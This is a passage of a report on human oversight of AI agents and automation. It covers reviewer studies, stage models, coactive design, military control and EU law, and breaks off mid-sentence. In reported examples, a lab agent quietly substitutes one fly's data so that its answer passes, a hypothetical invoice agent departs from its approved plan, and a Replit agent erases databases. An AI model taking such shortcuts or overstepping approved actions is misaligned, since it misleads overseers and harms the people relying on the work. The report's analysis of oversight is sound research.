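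After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor. It left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second pause and cut the top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. It also changed the analysis so the software keeps an object's history when its label changes and allows for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time without a driver's help. If the simulation is right, better analysis would have made the last-second intervention unnecessary.

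### Bainbridge's irony

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with relying on people to supervise machines. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator has to monitor it and step in when it fails, but loses the practice and awareness needed to step in. The problem gets worse as the machine becomes more capable.

The irony covers both attention and skill, but the Tempe crash illustrates only the problem of attention. The NTSB ruled out the driver's inexperience or unfamiliarity with the system as factors. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so a driver there had little reason to expect trouble on any particular evening.

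A more reliable agent can be the better choice even if people check its work less carefully. In a hypothetical case, an invoice agent improves from 40 errors per 1,000 invoices to 10, and the clerk reviewing them grows complacent and catches 20% of errors instead of 50%. Uncaught errors still fall from 20 to 8. However, the clerk now catches 2 errors instead of 20 in the same hours of work, and a firm that assumes the clerk still catches 50% will underestimate its losses.

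Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and questioning conclusions, the skills they need to judge the agent's work. Experts gradually lose these skills, and beginners may never acquire them. Careless reviewing could also affect the next model, because companies train models partly on people's responses.

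They want developers to build in deliberate points of friction and interfaces that help people understand the situation again. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their knowledge of the work. For example, a firm could have its clerk process twenty invoices a week without the agent, to keep the clerk in practice and provide an independent check.

The argument is plausible, but the case for lost skill is less certain than the case for lost attention. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to write or think. One early study, for example, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and test them with planted errors.

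### Silent defects and visible failures

Reviewing finished work removes the time pressure of the Tempe crash, but people still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

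They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

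Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people checked something but nothing specific to the task. They reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant.

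Participants seldom seemed to know when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

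A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the silent defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the comparison is only suggestive. If alertness does fade after a single correct task, it is little help where failures are rare.

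### A clearer record of the agent's work

Reviewers might do better with a clearer account of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent did not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

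In the second study, participants judged finished answers with three new displays. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart helped least.

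The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to be informative with 12 people. The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect.

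The detailed results are less encouraging than the averages. Participants judged 24 wrong answers with each display, and the published figures imply that they accepted 11 in both cases. The whole gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident on average with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record described as met, even if the record was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the ticks reassured people. Ticks beside an overpayment might reassure a clerk in the same way.

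### Oversight at work

Laboratory participants have to review something because the researcher asks them to. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, reports that developers in ordinary jobs rarely watch their agents. Most never actively followed the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it only skimmed. They did most of their checking afterwards.

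One reason is that they gave the agent small tasks, which it finished quickly. Another is that correcting an agent mid-task often failed. One developer explained that the agent didn't recover when given new information, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Interrupting was therefore useful mainly for ending a failing attempt early.

Reviewing finished code was also hard, because the developers hadn't written it. One of them struggled to change a font size. Each time the agent fixed a mistake, developers had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. Some still read every line, but many relied on shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, or that a quick look would reveal any serious problem. When they didn't know a programming library, they trusted the agent. These shortcuts save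 time, but developers who rely on passing tests would miss the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which were designed to pass them.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025. The interviews show which habits exist, but not how common those habits are or how many errors they let through.

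Passi and Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine scientific work. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and would have passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work.

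Someone who reviewed only the result would have approved a method that will probably fail on the next group of flies. But reviewing the method takes time. In another example from the same paper, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, about as many as a research paper.

The laboratory's lead researcher had an easier way to check one analysis. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot of the two should show waves that rise and fall in turn. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The check doesn't rely on the agent's report, because the researcher already knows what a correct result must look like. It can still miss small errors. If one program counts video frames from zero and another counts from one, and the agent confuses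 the two, every label shifts by one frame and the plot still looks right.

Samir Passi co-wrote the developer study, the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, and the account of the laboratory, so the agreement among these three works is weaker support than agreement among three independent teams would be.

### When late control is enough

Control over execution works well when an action is slow, visible and reversible. The crew who saved a 737 MAX the day before the Lion Air crash could see the trim moving, had time to try the switches and could undo the movement. A clerk is in an even better position if the bank lists each payee and holds transfers until the next morning, because a mistake noticed that day can be corrected before any money moves.

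If an action can be undone, the reviewer has until the harm becomes permanent, which may be weeks later. This is probably one reason developers can get by without watching their agents. They can restore an earlier version of the code, and new code usually affects nobody until someone releases it. The same agents are much more dangerous with access to live systems. The developer study mentions an agent made by Replit that erased databases.

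Firms can make some actions slower and easier to undo. The agent can move files to a holding folder for thirty days instead of deleting them, keep emails in the outbox for an hour, and schedule payments for the following day. These delays are inconvenient, and they protect the firm only if somebody checks the pending actions in time, for example by reading the list of the next day's payments.

Late control fails when any of the three properties is missing. The Tempe driver had only seconds to react. In the fly experiment there was no time pressure, but nothing in the output looked wrong. A payment to a fraudster may be slow and visible but still impossible to recover once the account is empty. High volume can also defeat late control, since a clerk who could easily check one transfer in a minute cannot check forty that go out in the same minute.

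### Correcting the next run

A review that comes too late to stop one mistaken payment can still prevent later ones. Suppose the agent mishandles credit notes and overpays four invoices a week by €50 each. If nobody notices, the firm loses €10,400 in a year. If a monthly review finds the pattern and someone corrects the agent's instructions, the loss stops at about €800, even if the firm recovers none of it. But the same review would come too late to prevent a single €80,000 payment to a fraudster.

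A correction has to address the cause of a mistake, such as a folder that the agent never searches. One developer interviewed kept and constantly improved a file of standing instructions for the agent, and called it the most important asset in the project.

Reviews can also improve the overseers. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions before they started the next three. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Practice may explain some of this improvement, and their confidence matched their results no better than before. Still, a clerk is unlikely to improve without learning which approved payments were wrong.

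Reviewers should also examine runs that appear to have gone well. Uber usually looked at recordings only after someone had reported a driver, so it was unlikely to discover a habit that nobody reported. The biologists would not have learned about the single fly if they had examined only the failed answers.

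## Whether an agent's decisions divide into stages

Most agents built on language models work in a loop, so an invoice agent that gathers information, analyses it, chooses and pays, doing each once, is a simplification. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* traces this loop to early designs such as ReAct, in which a model reasons about what to do next, acts, observes the result and reasons again. One task can take hundreds of these cycles, so "the choice stage" may not refer to anything in them. Researchers and engineers had raised related doubts about dividing up automated work long before language models existed.

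### One invoice in six cycles

Suppose the clerk approves a plan to check the April invoice against the contract, pay it if the price matches, and query it otherwise. The agent then goes through the loop six times.

| Cycle | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The price needs checking | Opens the contract | The contract price is €4,200, as billed |
| 2 | The invoice mentions "revised terms" | Searches the archive for an amendment | No results |
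| 3 | The supplier may have published the terms | Logs in to the supplier's website and downloads the March amendment | The new price is €3,780 |
| 4 | The bill is €420 too high | Looks up the payment deadline | Payment is due today, with a fee for lateness |
| 5 | A query would take days, so pay the undisputed part now | Sends €3,780 | The bank confirms the transfer |
| 6 | The other €420 is still in dispute | Emails the supplier | No reply yet |

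In the third cycle, the agent gathers information in a way that has side effects, as it did with the one-cent test transfer. If the website notifies the supplier of the download, and the firm has ten days from receipt to object to the new terms, the agent's lookup starts that period. In the fifth cycle, the agent departs from the plan. The clerk approved paying the bill in full or querying it, not paying part of it. A part payment may be sensible, but a clerk who knew that this supplier suspends deliveries over part payments would have refused.

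At the scale of a single cycle, the agent goes through all four stages: it takes in an observation, interprets it, picks a next step and carries it out. An invoice that takes six cycles therefore has 24 points at which a person could step in, and forty such invoices have 960, which is too many for anyone to oversee.

Because the agent works in a loop, it doesn't go through the stages once in a fixed order, but it still performs their functions. For example, it looks for something in the second cycle and spends money in the fifth. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their four stages were a gross simplification, that the stages overlap in time, and that people may cycle through them. They wanted a structure that would be useful in practice.

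Loops change how a firm has to apply its controls. A checkpoint "after analysis and before payment" has no fixed place in a loop, but a check on every action that changes something outside the agent would apply to the third, fifth and sixth cycles.

Approval of a plan also has to lapse when the plan changes. Airline crews have long dealt with such changes. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a working group's 2013 report to the FAA, cites an airline that found only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it in the flight computer. Air traffic control changed the rest, often to be helpful. Crews are supposed to check each new entry, but they often don't because the systems are so reliable. Observers linked such changes to about 30% of the poor or marginal ratings they gave crews for using automation before take-off. A firm that asked its clerk to approve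 every revision could expect the clerk to skip checks too. It might do better to have the agent ask for approval again only when a change affects the payee or the amount, or adds a step that nobody can undo.

The line between analysis and choice is hardest to find in a loop. In the fifth cycle, the agent interprets the situation and decides what to do in a single sentence, much as experienced fire commanders often do both at once. A firm that wants a boundary there has to build one, for instance by making the agent record the amount owed and the supporting clause before it can propose anything. Designs that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads untrusted text also build in a boundary. So whether an agent has stages depends partly on how its developers design it.

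### A whole cycle inside "execution"

Suppose the invoice agent passes each approved payment to a second agent that deals with the bank. The clerk knows this step as "send payment" and regards it as execution. The bank rejects one transfer because the supplier's account has closed. The second agent searches the firm's email, finds a message with a new account number, decides that the message is genuine and sends the money. The clerk approved the supplier and the amount, but the second agent gathered evidence, assessed it and chose the account during the execution step.

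The four stages apply again to the second agent, but that doesn't tell the firm how far down the chain of delegation to look. The firm can test whether an instruction delegates a choice by asking whether two ways of complying with it could differ in a way the firm cares about. "Pay this supplier" delegates a choice because it leaves the account open, whereas "Send €3,780 to the account ending 4471" leaves nothing important open. The firm can take that choice back by including the account number in the instruction and requiring the second agent to report a failed transfer instead of solving the problem itself.

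This is harder when another company runs the second agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that open protocols now let agents exchange tasks without seeing inside each other, but do not make the delegation trustworthy. Jamieson and Skraaning faced a related problem while working on designs for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation, and the four stages do not answer these questions either.

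### Why some practitioners gave up on levels

People who operate automated systems have long complained that ordered levels do not describe their work. According to the FAA working group, several airlines at first had policies that defined rigid levels of automation, but concluded from experience that these "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately, and the possible combinations have no obvious order. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

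Thinking in levels can also lead to poor advice when something goes wrong. Some airlines told confused pilots to turn off all the automation. The working group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disengage the autopilot and keep the automatic thrust. Similarly, a clerk who begins to doubt the invoice agent may find it more useful to withdraw its permission to pay, while still letting it search, than to shut it down.

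Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, went through two well-known lists of levels of automation and asked whether anyone there found the idea useful, and nobody did. Car makers have kept their levels, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the industry's 2016 standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both control the car's movement.

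The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US military to abandon levels of autonomy. The Board objected that they focus attention on the computer instead of on how it works with its operator. They also imply that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission, when it performs several functions at once, some with a person involved and some without. The Board thought that Sheridan's levels were a way to describe who is doing what at a given moment, and that the military had misread them as steps in a development programme. In its view, this had led to brittle designs that needed extra staff.

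The airlines' views come from interviews, and the silent room at a workshop is an anecdote, so none of this is experimental evidence. But these people would have benefited from a working tool, which makes their lack of interest informative.

Their complaint, though, is mainly about a single ladder of levels, and the four-stage model gives each function its own level. The Board's replacement still divides cognitive functions between people and computers, but it lets the division change from one phase of a mission to the next, and from the vehicle's operator to the team leader to the commander. A firm could vary the division in both ways. It might let the agent pay small bills unaided except in the week before payday, when it would need approval. It might also give the clerk control over single payments and the finance manager control over sources.

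Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this defence. They warn that separate scales for each stage or system could describe only one arrangement at a time, without giving designers general predictions. That is a serious problem for a scientific theory, but less serious for a firm that only needs to describe its own arrangement and can then measure how many errors its clerk catches.

### When automation changes the job

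Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject dividing up tasks by asking who does what. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the heading of lists that designers have used to allocate work. The lists rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how people and machines can get along.

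Before the firm bought its agent, the clerk read every contract and delivery note to pay the bills, and so learned which suppliers change their terms in spring and which answer the telephone. A chart of the new arrangement would show gathering and analysis moving to the agent while choice stays with the clerk. But the clerk now approves payments without having read anything, and has new work that is not on the chart, such as reconstructing what the agent did and explaining its mistakes to suppliers.

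Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that these critics had misdescribed their framework, and defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust as things researchers can measure. Their reply has some merit, because their 2000 paper made the effects on people the first test of any division of work. However, the model includes no method for discovering the new work, so somebody has to watch the clerk to find it.

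Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the stages-and-levels model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of David Kaber's doubts about using it in design. Kaber criticised the evidence for levels but still found them useful. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly.

Whether the four stages are an adequate simplification depends on how they are used. A simplification is harmless if it leaves out only what makes no difference to the decision at hand. The four stages are enough to show that a clerk with an "approve" button has no control over the agent's sources, but not to predict how closely that clerk will be reading the requests a year from now.

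### Observing, predicting and directing

The most developed alternative is coactive design, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set out in *Coactive Design*. They start from the ways people and machines depend on each other, and make no assumptions about the order in which either acts. Designers list the subtasks and what each one requires, then note who could perform each subtask, how reliably, and who could help. Help may be necessary, as when a robot cannot lift a load alone, or it may only make the work faster or more reliable.

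For each form of help they want to support, designers work out three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see what it needs to know about the other, the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions.
- **Directability:** each can influence the other, whether by an order, a correction or a warning.

One example is a robot that cannot always tell whether it can drive over an obstacle. A person can help only if they see the obstacle, know that the robot will ask before it proceeds, and can give an answer that changes its route.

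Observability and directability resemble the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. Predictability adds the requirement that the clerk know in advance when the agent will ask for help and what it will do if nobody answers.

Here are the two approaches applied to the invoice agent:

| Subtask | Stage model | Coactive design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find all amendments | Gathering, by the agent | The clerk sees which folders the agent searched, knows it will report any it could not open, and can add others |
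| Interpret "delivery" | Analysis, by the agent | The clerk sees the clause, knows the agent will ask if the meaning affects the price, and can replace its reading |
| Approve the payment | Choice, by the clerk | The agent learns why the clerk refused, and the clerk knows what it will do next and can change the amount |
| Send the transfers | Execution, by the agent | The clerk sees which transfers have gone, knows when the next will go, and can pause between them |

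The stage model quickly shows that the clerk enters the process late and depends on two earlier stages. Coactive design shows what the approval step lacks, such as a way for the agent to learn why the clerk refused. It also covers help the clerk gives the agent. For example, if the supplier mentions a price cut to the clerk on the telephone, the clerk needs a way to tell the agent. A diagram of who controls which stage would not show that need.

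The method's drawback is its level of detail, since four subtasks, three requirements and two directions give 24 questions, and every sub-agent adds more. It does not identify which answers matter most for preventing harm. It also aims at good teamwork, which is different from oversight, because a clerk and an agent that understand each other perfectly could still pay a fraudster.

The main evidence for coactive design comes from a 2013 contest in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Johnson and colleagues were on the winning team, which scored 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up scored 39. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful attempt as a script and replayed it, but this often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator could no longer intervene. Showing the operator each step in advance was not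 enough, since any failure meant starting over with a new script. The approach worked once the operator could change, repeat or skip a step.

In five contest runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time. Controls that people rarely use can still decide the outcome. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient on-screen model of the arm and 1% through older joint-by-joint controls, but the team says it would have failed three of the five runs without the older controls.

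A contest win does not show how much a design method helped, because the teams also differed in skill and in how well their robots walked. The operator also worked closely with one robot for up to half an hour at a time. A clerk with 1,000 invoices cannot give each one that much attention, so the scripting example is most relevant to the few payments that are large or unusual.

### Setting goals and limits beforehand

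The four stages begin once an agent has a goal, so they leave out earlier decisions about what the agent is for and what it must not do. The professor in Baum and colleagues' paper writes these decisions down before the agent starts. For the invoice agent, one such decision is whether to pay as early as possible or as late as the contract allows.

Military targeting has recognisable phases even though the process loops. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018), a legal scholar who observed exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners, describes the six phases in NATO's doctrine. The first sets the commander's objectives and guidance, the second develops and validates targets, and the third matches weapons or other means to them. Before the first phase, NATO's political council sets the overall aims, the restrictions and the approved types of target. In practice the phases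 overlap, run at the same time and feed back into each other, although they look sequential. Soldiers still find it useful to name them.

Ekelhof (2019) argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that meaningful human control, as diplomats discuss it, is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. An earlier post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), gives the main example. On a cloudy, rainy night, an F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Other people have already chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the weapon. The pilot flies to the area and presses a switch when the computer indicates the right moment. The pilot typically never sees the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or assess whether the attack is lawful.

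Ekelhof argues that control over this attack is spread over many people in different phases, so the question should be whether the military organisation controls the critical decisions. Someone who looked only at the trigger would conclude that people have little control over the attack, even though the aircraft has a human pilot. Consistent with this, CNA, an American research organisation, concluded from recent military operations that control focused on the trigger pull will not adequately protect civilians.

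When control is spread out, people may rely too much on one another's checks. The pilot trusts the planners, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and the planners may trust an intelligence report that is no longer correct. As a result, nobody may understand the whole operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition guards against this by requiring at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. Ekelhof's description of how armed forces distribute control is not evidence that they do it well. The political guidance at the top is often vague, and according to US Air Force doctrine, people absorbed in daily details can slip into "blind target servicing".

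Limits that people set beforehand are particularly useful for AI agents because loops and nesting do not weaken them. If software enforces the rule "pay only accounts in the register", the rule applies in every cycle, and the firm can impose it on every sub-agent. It would have stopped the payment to the account number in the email. A rule that part payments need the clerk's consent would have stopped the agent in the fifth cycle of the April invoice.

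Some limits make sense only across cycles, such as a ceiling on a day's total spending. Others concern time, such as how long an agent keeps its goals, memory and credentials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats this duration separately from the authority that people delegate to the agent. An agent that keeps its login to a supplier's website after the April invoice is paid has access it no longer needs.

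Goal-setting is also a stage, in the sense that people can exercise control at that point, but it need not be repeated for each decision, since one set of limits may cover 1,000 invoices. The later controls are still necessary for cases that people did not foresee when they set the limits.

### What "stage" can still mean

The four stages cannot be treated as a fixed schedule for agents, because a single checkpoint between two of them will miss whatever the agent reads, reinterprets or decides afterwards. A single stage or level also cannot describe an agent that searches freely, asks before paying and hands work to other agents.

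Stage names are still useful for describing what an action does and where a mistake began. Suppose the agent misreads a date in one cycle, so it searches the wrong year's folder in the next and misses the amendment. This looks like a gathering error, but tracing the run back shows that it started in analysis. The firm can then correct how the agent reads dates instead of giving it more folders to search. The firm can also use these names to set permissions, as long as an action that serves two functions has to satisfy the rules for both.

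The experiments on wrong advice also apply to an agent that works in cycles, because they concern what a person receives. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots either a description of the icing or an instruction for dealing with it, and the comparison did not depend on how the software had produced either one. However many cycles an agent goes through before it contacts the clerk, the firm can still decide whether the message will be "the amended contract price is €3,780" or "pay €3,780".

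## Where laws and official guidance place the human

Laws may already restrict a firm's choice of where its clerk should step in. Most of these laws require human involvement, but working out at which stage takes some reading.

### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, this concerns the choice stage, and a company can avoid the article by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely closed this loophole in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

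SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. It scores a person by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and using the group's past behaviour to estimate, for example, how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

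Article 22 has three conditions, and the CJEU found that the score met all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court read this broadly enough to cover a calculated probability.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.
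3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is already a decision. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally don't know how the score is produced.

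The ruling moves the legal test from the choice stage back to the analysis stage. Refusals do not count as human decisions if a loan officer signs whatever the score suggests. But the ruling does not give the loan officer control over the analysis. It makes the scoring unlawful unless the contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. Even then, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Applicants will usually use these powers after a refusal.

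### How much reliance is too much

The CJEU did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court based its finding of reliance on the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts, so a court with different facts could reach a different result.

According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, several German regional courts sided with consumers. The Bayreuth court presumed that lenders who pay for a score rely on it, unless SCHUFA can show otherwise. The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg wanted specific proof that the score had determined the individual refusal. A rejected applicant can hardly supply that proof, because the bank has the evidence.

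On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA credit scores back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. Beata Hubrig's commentary on the rulings, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), explains that courts should now presume the score caused a refusal if the refusal came shortly after SCHUFA sent it. However, people have a right to a detailed explanation of the calculation only once they have suffered a concrete disadvantage. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that requiring a disadvantage first reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

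PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that, in OQ's own case, the Wiesbaden court rejected the commissioner's view that SCHUFA had told OQ enough. The ruling followed a CJEU judgment of February 2025 that clarified the right to an explanation.

The presumption is useful in court, but timing and the share of low scorers a bank refuses are both crude measures of how much it relies on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If 900 of them would have failed its income check anyway, the score made a difference to only 50. A better test would be to change the score in a copy of the application and see whether the decision changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would use the same method to test whether a system tracks a reason. Only the bank can run this test, but PayTechLaw advises lenders to document how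 much weight they give the score, which would at least leave a record to examine.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one firm both produces the assessment and makes the decision. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved. If a firm's own agent labels a self-employed supplier a likely fraudster and the clerk always blocks the payment, the supplier at least knows whom to ask. But the court's reasoning about reliance still seems to apply.

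German law also had rules about the information that goes into a score. The calculation had to use demonstrably relevant data and a scientifically recognised method, and it could not rest on addresses alone. An unpaid bill that no court had confirmed and the debtor had not acknowledged could normally count only after two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and only if the debtor had not contested it. These rules control information gathering, much like a finance manager's rules for an agent's sources. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was enough to authorise scoring, because it regulated the use of a score and not its production. A new provision on scoring was due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

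### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for scoring people's credit or selecting job applicants. An agent that only pays suppliers would normally fall outside this category. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article's fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, and each ability applies mainly to one or two of the four stages.

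| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Analysis and execution |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Choice |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Analysis |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Choice, and execution where the output has already taken effect |
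| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Execution |

None of the clauses lets the overseer direct what the system looks for. A loan officer could have all five abilities and still refuse an applicant because the system missed a payment record. Clause (a) would help if the officer knew that the system often misses such records, but not if the file showed no sign of a gap. Other parts of the Act make organisations responsible for inputs. Providers have duties about the data they use to develop a system, and companies that control a system's input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

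The clauses on analysis are also fairly weak. Someone can correctly interpret a score of 43 as, say, a 12% risk of default without being able to test whether 12% is right for the applicant. A person can also be aware of automation bias and still follow bad advice.

A stricter rule in the fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Here the law does require people to check the system's assessment, which is the right thing to check, although two people looking at the same blurred photograph are not fully independent.

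Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, a lender in December 2026 must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but can still be preparing for Article 14.

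### Policies that assume oversight works

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee systems effectively, but it does not require proof that they do. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found the same omission in older rules. His 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by letting vendors and agencies shift the blame to others.

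He proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it before the agency could start.

Testing is feasible, and its results can't be assumed in advance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Some arrangements do work despite that average, and Green's rule would make agencies find out whether theirs is one of them. But the rule would be expensive for small agencies, and a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

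The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, made a related argument in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper goes through twelve mistaken assumptions about overseers and the systems they oversee, with a case for each. Several cases involve people who could override a system on paper:

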